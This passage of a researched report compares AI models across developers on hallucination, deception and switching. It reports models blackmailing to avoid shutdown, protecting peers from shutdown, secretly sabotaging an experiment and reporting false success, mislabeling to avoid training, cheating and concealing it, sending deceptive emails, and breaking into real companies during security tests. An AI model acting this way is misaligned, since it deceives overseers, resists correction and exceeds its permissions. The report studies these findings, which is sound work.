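Much of it comes from greater knowledge rather than greater restraint, though. Fable 5.2 gets 79 percent of the questions right, so a score of 67 means it gets about 12 percent wrong, which is more than half of the 21 percent it doesn't get right. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models know less than Fable 5.2, but their hallucination rate is only 4 percent, so when they don't know an answer they almost always avoid giving a false one. A Fable user who is unsure of an obscure fact could therefore learn a good deal by asking one of these Gemini models, even if it declines to answer.

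A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself make a model useful. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8 percent. Scores also depend on the penalty for wrong answers. At a threshold of 90 percent, where each wrong answer loses 9 points, Fable's answers would score well below zero, although a model told about the higher penalty might answer fewer questions.

It's unclear whether the benchmark caused any of this. Google's models changed the most. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led mainly because of its accuracy and still hallucinated often. But Google had other reasons to reduce hallucination, such as customer complaints, and there is no comparable group of developers who never saw the benchmark. Anthropic's position went the other way, since its models had stood out for low hallucination rates at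 launch, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), and its best model now leads on knowledge instead. If the benchmark does put pressure on developers, they have responded in different ways.

Artificial Analysis also penalizes wrong answers in a more prominent ranking, its overall Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 percent of the index and avoiding hallucination for 5 percent, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. For a model that gets half the questions right and declines the rest, one more right answer raises the index by as much as one wrong answer lowers it, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely right than wrong. But another 10 percent of the index comes from a version of Humanity's Last Exam that gives credit only for right answers.

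### Changing a shared test

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in each question. They doubt that separate honesty tests will be enough, because admitting ignorance lowers a model's score on every benchmark that counts only right answers. By contrast, a developer can use one new test to correct a model that starts too many replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't hurt the model's other scores.

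In their experiment with four companies' models, each question stated how it would be scored. The models did better by checking two answers against each other, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 0, 1, 3 or 9 points. With no penalty, they used the check to choose the better answer instead of declining. The same safeguard would have lowered all four companies' scores on an accuracy leaderboard but raised them under the new rule. This suggests that a few benchmark authors could give many developers a reason to reduce bluffing without persuading each company separately.

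Stating the penalty was not enough. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when they lost 3 or 9 points per wrong answer, which is worse than if they had refused every question. Real users rarely say how serious a mistake would be, and a model might learn to be careful only when the prompt includes a penalty. Developers could also make models too cautious. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. If rival models all decline the same question, the user still has no answer, but at least has not received a false one.

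## Deception tests run on several developers' models

Shared text, training methods and benchmarks give rival models similar incentives to mislead people. To find out whether they do so in the same situations, researchers have to test models from several developers on the same scenarios. In most of these tests, the models work as agents in a fictional workplace. Researchers give each model files, messages and permissions, then check whether it breaks its instructions and, if so, whether it tells anyone.

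### Early tests and the wording of prompts

In the best-known early example, a 2025 Anthropic scenario, models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Anthropic also found that models took harmful actions in scenarios involving corporate espionage and murder. Later that year, OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research reported that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sometimes covertly withheld or distorted information that mattered to their task.

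Some of this depended on how the researchers worded the prompts. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes research, published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, in which attempts to avoid shutdown fell to almost nothing when the prompt did not stress the importance of the model's original goal. Companies almost never include that emphasis in their own prompts. So when every company's model failed an early test, an unusual prompt was one thing they had in common.

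### Disobeying in secret and in the open

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) tested whether models would protect another AI model from being shut down. The researchers gave each model a task, such as grading the other model's work or clearing files from a server, that would lead to the shutdown if done properly. They never asked it to protect the other model. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the work, told Kahn that the prompts did not stress that completing the task was important either.

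All eight models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers, protected the other model at least some of the time. Some inflated the other model's grade, disabled the shutdown, or copied the model to another server. Some did these things only when they believed nobody was monitoring them. The behavior was strongest when the two models had worked well together before. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown in 99.7 percent of those trials.

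That figure measures disobedience, which isn't always dishonest. An inflated grade gives the user a false belief, but a model can disable a shutdown without saying anything false. Kahn reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to do the job and called the shutdown unethical. A manager who gets that reply knows the assistant isn't cooperating. Counting both dishonest and honest disobedience as peer preservation makes the models look more alike in honesty than they are.

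A replication with five of the eight models confirmed the main result. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, perhaps because Google had changed the model. A published rate may therefore no longer describe the model customers now use.

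The replication also replaced the AI model with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. The four models in this comparison protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, so loyalty to other AIs is an unlikely explanation. The models may just be reluctant to give a grade that hurts someone, a more ordinary fault that could affect anyone who asks for an honest assessment of a colleague.

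When the researchers let the models reason for longer, though, Gemini 3 Flash protected the other model more often, while GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 did so less often. Post-training can also change the form of the behavior. In saved versions of the open model OLMo 3 from successive stages of post-training, total misbehavior hardly changed, but later versions copied the other model less often and were more likely to behave well only when monitored.

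In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) counted secret and open disobedience separately. In their scenario, the model is a research assistant at an AI company and has objected to an experiment that it believes would leave another model unable to withdraw its consent. Its managers have overruled the objection. An AI program played the people in the company, and GPT-5.5 sorted the finished transcripts. Twelve models each went through the scenario 20 times.

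Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the work in 11 of its 20 runs. In one, it made the experiment run without the change being tested, then reported a routine success. It admitted this only after the project leader asked direct questions. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 made an unauthorized backup without telling anyone in 1 of its 20 runs. The other ten models did nothing covert in a total of 200 runs.

Many of those ten did interfere, but they told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 openly blocked or changed the experiment in 13 runs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 each did so in 8. Models from rival companies were often willing to overrule their managers, but all except one rarely or never hid it.

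Twenty runs is a small sample. By the type of 95 percent confidence interval that Lynch and colleagues use, a model with no covert runs in 20 could have a true rate of up to 16 percent, and Gemini's could be anywhere from 34 to 74 percent. Those ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A more serious concern is that the researchers developed the scenario by trying it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Other models might act covertly in scenarios tailored to them. But Opus 4.5 never acted covertly, so tailoring alone doesn't produce the behavior.

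In another of their experiments, the Claude models did worst. Models had to label whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The AI had refused in every transcript, for example because the operator wanted help with mass surveillance, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74 percent of 90 attempts. When told that the opposite label would be used that way instead, it gave the wrong label in 3 percent.

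This is unusually good evidence of strategic deception, because the researchers changed only the consequence of telling the truth and the answer changed. But they chose transcripts about subjects on which Claude models tend to have strong moral views, and did not search as hard for subjects that would lead other companies' models to deceive.

The researchers also tested whether models would help a user deceive others. The founder of a startup that is closing down has paid himself $35,000, and asks the model to help with letters and files in ways that hide the payment from investors. The comparison counts runs in which the model falsified a company record. The following table covers one model from each of five developers, and its last column gives the share of wrong labels when the correct one would discourage refusals:

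| Model | Secretly altered an experiment | Falsified records for a user | Gave the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 (DeepSeek) | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 74% |

The worst result in each column comes from a different company's model. Claude wouldn't falsify records, but someone who chose it for that reason would have made a poor choice for labeling transcripts. Switching to Gemini for its accurate labels would have meant using the only model that often sabotaged work in secret. Models from the same company can also differ. Gemini 3 Flash falsified records in 13 of 20 runs, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in none.

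Even a single model can respond differently to the same scenario. GPT-5.5 hid the payment in some runs and refused to help in others. In at least one run, it warned the investors without the founder's knowledge.

### Promising the impossible

The models in those scenarios were mostly acting on a moral objection or helping a user commit fraud. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to everyday work, in which a customer wants software that can't be built as described. For example, a user might demand proof that a program has no defects after only a few days of testing. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive if the model recognized the problem in its written reasoning but still presented the goal as achievable. If the model never noticed the problem, they counted the answer as a failure of ability.

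They also tested requests to mislead other people, such as a request to report a failed software update as a success. There were 60 scenarios of each type, each in English and Chinese, so every model gave 120 answers per type. The researchers then repeated the scenarios with promises of rewards or with pressure, such as a warning about the consequences of failure. These are the rates of deceptive answers, with the last column from the version without rewards or pressure:

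| Model | Impossible request | Impossible request, with pressure | Request to mislead others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 2.5% | 55.0% | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 3.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | 35.8% | 60.8% | 56.7% |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 62.5% | 71.7% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 74.2% | 95.8% | 98.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 80.0% | 97.5% | 99.2% |
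| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 90.8% | 96.7% | 90.8% |

When impossible requests came without rewards or pressure, the models failed to notice the problem in only 2 percent of their answers. This suggests ignorance had little to do with the results, but the figure is based on reasoning the models wrote when asked, which may not reflect how they reached their answers.

*MASK* (2025), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, also separates lying from ignorance. The researchers first ask the model neutral questions to establish what it believes, then pressure it to say otherwise. They count the model as mistaken if it gives the same false answer both times, and as lying if it answers the neutral question truthfully but gives a false answer under pressure. An ordinary accuracy test would mark the false answer wrong in both cases.

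Two models that give in to the same pressure may both answer honestly once the pressure is gone, whereas two that lack the same fact will keep getting it wrong until someone supplies it. Liu and colleagues found that a short reminder to be honest, with permission to refuse, reduced deceptive answers to impossible requests from 63 to 18 percent across the four Chinese developers' models. Adding this reminder may help users more than switching from one of those models to another. It worked less well on requests to mislead others, where the rate fell from 79 to 40 percent and Kimi's remained at 83 percent.

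The published rates limit how much the models' failures can overlap, though they don't show which scenarios each model failed. Without pressure, GPT-5.5 gave deceptive answers to 3 of the 120 impossible requests, so all seven models failed together on at most 3. With pressure, Claude gave 2 deceptive answers, so the limit is 2. On requests to mislead others, Claude helped in about 1 of 120 answers when the user promised a reward and in none otherwise, so all seven models failed together at most once.

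Gemini 3.5 Flash gave deceptive answers to 109 of the impossible requests made without pressure. GPT-5.5 failed so rarely on these requests that it must have answered at least 105 of those 109, or 96 percent, honestly. Under pressure, GPT-5.5 would have been a much less reliable check on Gemini, because it gave deceptive answers more than half the time.

Comparing answers from DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemini would have been nearly useless to a user when the models were under pressure, because all three must have given deceptive answers to at least 90 percent of the same requests. Independent models with the same failure rates would also be expected to fail together about 90 percent of the time, so this overlap isn't evidence that the companies' training made their models fail together.

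A model's results on one test can be a poor guide to its results on another, even when the tests look similar. Gemini 3.5 Flash helped users mislead others in 91 percent of Liu and colleagues' cases but never falsified the startup's records in Lynch and colleagues' scenario. It may be more careful with an apparent financial crime than with a misleading software report. The two teams also used different measures, and Liu and colleagues counted any real help with the deception.

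Kimi K2.6 graded all the answers, including its own. It agreed with human graders on 94 of 100 sample answers and gave itself the highest rate of helping users mislead others, so there is no obvious sign that it favored itself. Grading mistakes could easily explain the difference between GPT-5.5's 2.5 percent and Claude's 3.3 percent on impossible requests, but not the gap between either model and Gemini's 91 percent.

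### Whether models admit to cheating

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models say, when asked directly, that they broke instructions. It had three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview) look for a hidden piece of text in a simulated computer network without breaking the rules of the exercise. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five sometimes tried to cheat. When asked afterward, they did not reliably mention it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

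As with programming tests, cheating here is an honesty failure only if the model conceals it. Some of the models' answers may have been honest mistakes. AISI notes that the models often described forbidden actions as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. In other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took the action anyway.

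The five models used many different methods. AISI found no clear link between how capable they were and how often they cheated, and concluded that the details of each model's training matter a great deal. That fits the earlier argument that rewards for passing tests can teach cheating, but AISI compared finished models from only two companies, so its results can't show which part of the training was responsible. An AI monitor identified the attempts and may have missed some, so AISI treats its figures as minimums.

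One of the most persistent attempts came in an exercise that AISI had accidentally made unsolvable. The model tried to get into AISI's own systems through an outside service and set off a security alert. Liu and colleagues' impossible requests also leave a model with no honest way to give users what they want. Such tasks may trigger dishonesty across rival models, as one would expect if training rewards only success. But Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost always responded honestly to the impossible requests when nobody pressured them, so the trigger does not affect every model equally.

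### Break-ins during security tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests. This appears to be the clearest case of rival models failing together.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases on July 30, and the company later found a fourth. OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar case on August 4. Meta disclosed its own the next day and blamed a testing partner for mistakenly giving its model internet access (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026).

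The four companies had used the same outside tester, Irregular, which builds simulated networks for models to attack. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the main incident to a single scenario, in which Irregular had given a fictional company a name that matched a real internet domain. The models had internet access they weren't supposed to have, and some searched for the fictional company and attacked the real one. A spokesperson confirmed to Sabin that the same security issues were behind the Gemini incidents.

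A shared test set-up was therefore a common cause, and it also explains why the disclosures came close together. Irregular told the companies about the problem in late July, and they announced the incidents over the following weeks. Gemini's break-ins had happened in May and the fourth Claude incident in January, so the disclosures are not evidence that the companies' models all got worse that summer.

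Irregular went further and argued that the cases were "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, rejected this in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He has a point, because the Claude cases involved much more than the mistaken name. In one, the model uploaded malicious software to a public repository that programmers use. In another, it scanned thousands of targets before breaking into an unrelated company.

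The faulty set-up gave the models an opportunity, but they differed in what they did with it. Google said that Gemini stopped once it determined that the companies were real. Anthropic examined three of its cases in depth and found a different pattern in each:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack it.
- An internal research model decided that it was inside a copy of the entire internet, then stopped when it realized its mistake. When Anthropic reran the case from various points, the model usually carried on, so the good outcome may have been luck.
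- Claude Mythos 5 carried on despite considerable evidence that its surroundings were real. In reruns, it stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous proof.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of its four cases, so the failures were more of judgment and restraint than of honesty. But its findings on Mythos 5 leave some doubt about what the model believed. In follow-up questioning, the model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Measurements of its internal activity also weakly suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

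Anthropic first described the break-ins as closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly stated that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too much on those statements, and that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google does not consider the Gemini incidents a case of misalignment. The two companies' published conclusions therefore differ, but the difference may reflect their investigations as much as their models. Anthropic has arranged for the independent evaluator METR to examine its cases.

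These incidents can't be used to compare developers' failure rates. Irregular reports that they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, but it doesn't give the number of runs for each developer. A developer that ran more tests, or searched its records more thoroughly, would probably find more incidents. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts.

The clearest deception came in an AISI test unrelated to Irregular's mistake. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools. It identified 19 actions outside the permitted scope, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that these included inventing identities on the software-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The people deceived had no part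 in the test. OpenAI's description of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions mentions no such emails, which suggests that Mythos sent them.

The count of 17 to 2 overstates how precisely the models can be compared, because the researchers traced all 19 actions to a few connected behaviors. The actions also weren't independent. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that the other developer's agent had left in public view, so one company's model made it easier for a rival's to misbehave. This link between the models did not come from similar training.

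### Which kind of correlation the tests show

The tests support the weakest meaning of "correlated", that every developer's models sometimes fail, much better than the stronger ones. The results below come from the versions without added rewards or pressure:

| Behavior tested | Developers | Models that did it at least once | Range of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting another model from shutdown | 6 | 8 of 8 | Up to 99% |
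| Secretly altering an experiment | 6 | 2 of 12 | 0% to 55% |
| Falsifying records for a user | 6 | 11 of 13 | 0% to 100% |
| Misleading a user about an impossible request | 7 | 7 of 7 | 2.5% to 91% |
| Helping a user mislead others | 7 | 6 of 7 | 0% to 99% |
| Trying to cheat in a security exercise | 2 | 5 of 5 | Above 0% for all five |

Every developer in these tests had at least one model that failed at least one of them. For most of the behaviors, the models clearly fail at different rates, and the gaps are far too large to come from small samples alone. Most likely, some kind of failure is common, but the rates and triggers differ from model to model.

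It is harder to tell whether the models fail on the same items. Lynch and colleagues repeated a single scenario 20 times for each behavior they counted, which shows how often a model fails in that scenario but not whether two models fail in the same scenarios. Liu and colleagues' 120 cases are better suited to the question, but answering it would require each model's result on each case. The limits calculated above rule out much overlap between Claude's failures and those of the other six models, but those six could still share many failures with one another.

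Little evidence shows whether rival models are getting more deceptive at the same time. Anthropic tested newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That is an improvement at one company, on a test designed around that company's failure. To show a common trend, researchers would need to run the same test on several developers' models year after year. Lynch and colleagues want to build fixed, shared versions of their scenarios, which would also reduce the advantage of models that the scenarios weren't designed around.

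Another weakness of all these comparisons is that models may behave differently when they suspect a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario, while models from other companies each did so in at most 2 of 20. It acted covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show that suspicion affected its behavior. But in a separate experiment, Anthropic suppressed the activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represents awareness of being tested, and the model's blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 percent. A rate of zero in a simulation may therefore understate how often a model would misbehave in real work, and the size of the error may differ between companies' models.

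The other weakness is that a single AI model grades all the others. Lynch and colleagues used GPT-5.5, and Liu and colleagues used Kimi K2.6. If the grader can't recognize a subtle form of deception, every developer's model will appear free of it, and repeating the test won't reveal the error. Liu and colleagues also checked a sample against human judgment, which helps if the people can recognize what the grader missed.

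## Switching to another provider

Some models did so much better than others on the deception tests that some users would gain a lot by changing provider. Switching can also help the people who stay, if developers see customers leaving, find out why, and make their models more honest. Hirschman explained when this works and when it fails in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970).

### Exit as a signal to managers

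Hirschman started with a firm whose product has got worse for reasons its managers could fix. Some customers leave, revenue falls, and the managers look for the cause. This process works best when customers differ in how quickly they react. If nobody notices the decline, the managers learn nothing, and if everyone leaves at once, the firm collapses before it can recover. If a few alert customers leave while the slower ones stay, the managers get a warning and have time to act on it.

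He also described an exception, which he called "competition as collusive behavior". Suppose every firm's product gets worse in the same way. Each firm loses dissatisfied customers but picks up its rivals' dissatisfied customers, so revenue holds steady and no manager sees a problem. The customers keep switching in search of a better product that doesn't exist, instead of complaining. The firms don't have to conspire for this to happen.

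In a hypothetical market, three chatbot providers have 300 users each. In one month, each provider misleads 20 percent of its users, or 60 people. A tenth of those notice and leave, splitting evenly between the two rivals. Each provider therefore loses 6 users, gains 3 from each rival, and ends the month with 300. If all three had misled only 5 percent of their users the month before, none of them could detect the increase from its total number of users.

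Now suppose one provider misleads only 5 percent of its users, or 15 people. It loses 1.5 users on average and still gains 6, for a net gain of 4.5. Each rival loses 6 and gains 3.75, for a net loss of 2.25. If this continues, the market settles with 600 users at the more honest provider and 150 at each rival. The share of all users who are misled in a month falls from 15 to 10 percent, even if no model improves. But getting halfway there takes almost four years because so few people notice.

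Overlap between the models' failures affects these results only indirectly. People sometimes discover a falsehood when another chatbot contradicts it, which happens less often when the models share falsehoods. If shared falsehoods cut the proportion of people who notice from a tenth to a twentieth, the more honest provider's monthly gain also halves.

Hirschman's exception weakens if dissatisfied users can give up chatbots. If a third of those leaving did so, three equally dishonest providers would each lose 6 users and gain only 4. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 chatbot users in late 2025, most of them from online technology communities. Among 69 paying ChatGPT customers, about 20 percent said they would switch to a competitor if the price rose by a quarter, and 14 percent said they would stop using AI tools. People may react differently to dishonesty than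 to a price rise. In a growing market, new users can also hide the loss of old ones.

### What a better model fixes

Real models fall between these two versions of the market. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfill and gave them to 17 open models. Some were for something mathematically impossible, such as an exact count of the different items in a stream of data using a fixed amount of memory. Others named software that doesn't exist, such as a JavaScript package called dotenv-vault-lite. The researchers counted a failure when a model wrote code that relied on something nonexistent or impossible.

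Failure rates varied widely between models. Meta's CodeLlama 7B failed on 90 percent of the requests, while MiniMax-M3, from a Chinese developer, failed on 23 percent. Switching from CodeLlama 7B to MiniMax-M3 would avoid about 180 of 243 failures. The 17 models wrongly refused only 1 of 1,547 requests that could be fulfilled, so the better models weren't just refusing everything. However, on 8 of the 91 solvable requests, MiniMax-M3 used its whole text budget on reasoning and never answered.

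Switching between good models would achieve much less. The three best had failure rates of 23, 27 and 29 percent, and those differences could be due to chance. Moving to a larger model from the same developer doesn't always help. OpenAI's gpt-oss failed on 46 percent of requests in both the 20-billion-parameter version and the 120-billion-parameter version.

The type of request mattered even more than the model. Dasu and colleagues calculated that the request explained 34 percent of the variation in outcomes and the model 15 percent. Chance alone would credit the requests with about 6 percent, because each had only 17 answers, so the true gap is somewhat smaller. Larger models were much better at recognizing impossible tasks, but only a little better at recognizing invented packages:

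| Type of request | Models up to 7 billion parameters | 14 to 32 billion | 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretically impossible tasks | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| Plausible software or features that don't exist | 88% | 71% | 61% |
| JavaScript and Rust packages that don't exist (part of the row above) | 100% | 90% | 85% |

On 33 of the 270 requests, at least 16 of the 17 models failed, and on 11 of those all 17 failed. If the models had failed independently at their own rates, they would almost never have all failed on the same request. Some of this overlap exists because the test mixed easy and hard requests. MiniMax-M3 failed on about 62 requests, and switching to any other model in the test would not have helped with 11 of them.

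The paper's own figures suggest that switching models can help more than the paper concludes. All four of the smallest models, including CodeLlama, accepted all 22 nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages, while MiniMax-M3 accepted half. The paper's conclusion that replacing the worst model with the best would leave nearly all of the invented packages in place does hold for two other large models, gpt-oss 120B and DeepSeek-V3.2, which accepted all 22.

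Changing the wording may help as much as changing the model. Models failed on 43 percent of requests from someone who claimed to be learning the language and 64 percent of requests for an example for internal documentation. However, each request had only one wording, so differences between the requests may explain part of this gap.

These results may not apply to the products most people use, because the test included no closed models such as Claude or Gemini, and several of the models date from 2023 or 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses and agreed with human labels on 94 percent of a sample of 138, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the large gaps.

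### Dishonesty that users never discover

Switching depends on users noticing that something is wrong. In 1973, the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni described what are now called credence goods, whose quality buyers can't easily judge even after using them. A patient whose surgeon removes a healthy appendix feels the same afterward as one whose appendix was diseased, and both may recommend the surgeon.

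Some chatbot falsehoods are easier to notice than others. Of the faulty responses that Dasu and colleagues collected, 47 percent relied on a component that doesn't exist, so the program would normally fail before it ran. Another 43 percent used only real components and could run, but made a false claim about what the code did. If a program is supposed to be secure and isn't, its owner may not find out until someone breaks in, and perhaps not even then. Two thirds of all the faulty responses gave no hint of a problem.

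When dishonesty is hard to detect, switching can reward a provider for hiding it well. Suppose a provider in the earlier example still misleads 20 percent of its 300 users, but only one in 40 of them notices. It loses 1.5 users a month, the same number as the provider that misleads 5 percent of its users when one in ten of them notices. Managers at either provider could not tell from the number of users leaving which model was more honest.

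Flattery may be the form of dishonesty that users are least likely to punish by switching providers. When Awan and colleagues asked people what frustrated them most about chatbots, 38 of 170 responses mentioned hallucination and only 5 mentioned sycophancy. Yet every model that Conlon and Schwardmann tested flattered users on average. Either people don't notice flattery or it doesn't bother them much. Since raters often prefer agreeable answers, a provider could even gain customers by flattering them.

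### Users who can't leave, and people who never chose

Awan and colleagues describe the burden of switching as negligible, because a user can open another browser tab. That may be true for the people they surveyed, 82 percent of whom already used two or more chatbots. Switching is probably harder for someone with years of saved conversations, files and routines in one product, which *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) counts among the burdens of moving. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) reports that Google began connecting Gemini to people's Gmail, photos and search history early in 2026. A user who relies on those connections would lose them by moving to a more honest rival.

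Habit may also keep people from switching. In the survey, people whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated it 4.2 out of 5 on average, while those who had started with another product rated it 2.8. The first group may have grown attached to ChatGPT because it was familiar. But people who were happy with their first chatbot are also likely to have stayed with it, so the gap doesn't prove that habit causes loyalty.

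Many users have no choice of model. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that a growing share of firms use several models but that most concentrate on one. An employee of such a firm can complain to the manager who bought the software but usually can't replace it. Other people use whatever model comes inside a product they already have. In February 2026, 17 percent of US adults had used Microsoft's Copilot and 14 percent Meta AI, compared with 6 percent for Claude, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). Microsoft and Meta build these assistants into their office software and messaging apps, and someone who dislikes the assistant may not want to give up the app.

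A model's false answers can harm people who don't use it. When Dasu and colleagues asked MiniMax-M3 about a nonexistent package for removing malicious code from web pages, the model described it as a Microsoft product and explained how to install it. An attacker could publish harmful software under that name, and a programmer who trusted the answer would install it. Visitors to the programmer's website could then have their data stolen, and they couldn't prevent this by switching providers because they never used MiniMax-M3.

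Switching can even push developers toward dishonesty when customers want to mislead someone else. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Kimi K2.6 almost always helped users mislead other people, while Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did. A manager who wants to report a failed software update as a success therefore has a reason to switch from Claude to Kimi. The report's readers have the opposite interest, but they don't pay for the model.

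### How often people switch, and why

Paying customers leave AI companies often. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, analyzed card payments by US consumers from January 2021 to April 2026. Between 20 and 45 percent of a provider's customers were still paying after a year. Kitson (2026), in *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%*, gives approximate figures for three of the four companies at each stage:

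| Provider | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 77% | 65% | 55% | 45% |
| Anthropic | 65% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| xAI | 65% | 50% | 40% | not given |

Google kept just over 20 percent for a year.

OpenAI's figures are compatible with other data that seem to contradict them. CBS News reports that the bank PNC found AI subscriptions "getting stickier", with an average length of seven months. At OpenAI's rates, a new customer would also stay for an average of about seven months of the first year.

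High turnover makes it easy for a developer to overlook people who leave over dishonesty. In the earlier example, a provider that misled a fifth of its 300 users lost 6 of them in a month. At OpenAI's rate, a provider would lose 69 of 300 new customers in their first month for all reasons. Unless the company asks people why they are leaving and they answer truthfully, it is unlikely to notice those 6.

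The best-documented reasons for switching are new models and price. When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better model, the proportion of its rival's exclusive customers who start paying for its services rises by around 25 percent, according to Kitson. A price increase of 10 percent reduces demand by 46 percent. Egan and colleagues conclude that consumers see the services as increasingly close substitutes, which limits what companies can charge. But companies can compete on price and still sell products that all mislead people in the same way.

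As Nordqvist points out, card records don't explain why a customer chose or left a service. They also leave out free users and business accounts. Only 2.9 percent of the consumers in the data were paying for one of the four companies' services in April 2026, while ChatGPT alone had more than a billion monthly users worldwide by June (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*). Most users therefore pay nothing, and Hirschman's signal is weaker for them because the company loses no subscription revenue when they leave.

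Market shares are an even less direct measure of how many users leave a provider. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent a year later, while Gemini's rose from 15 to 25 percent. ChatGPT's share could have fallen without anyone leaving if new users mostly chose its competitors. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that a new Claude model drew users mainly from older Claude models, while Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without an obvious loss for other models. Neither release is good evidence that people were leaving one company for another.

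In the clearest recent case of switching, users left ChatGPT for Claude over politics. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours later. Built In's *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?* reports that Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's US ranking of free apps and that people gave political and ethical reasons for switching. Uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by more than 295 percent in March, according to BGR's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of ChatGPT*.

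Users may have switched to Anthropic for political reasons, but it had also released Claude 4.6 in February, and Kitson links that release to a tripling of its paying customers between January and April. The two events came too close together for these figures to separate their effects. Still, the episode suggests that users will leave a company over its conduct if the conduct is public and a rival visibly behaves differently. Most honesty failures happen in private conversations and meet neither condition.

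### The GPT-4o rollback as a case of voice

Complaints led to the best-known correction of a dishonest chatbot. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users, AI experts and former executives objected publicly, and VentureBeat (2025) reports that the model had supported outright delusions. Several journalists who wanted to write about the problem contacted the programmer Simon Willison, who calls it "a big story" (Willison, 2025).

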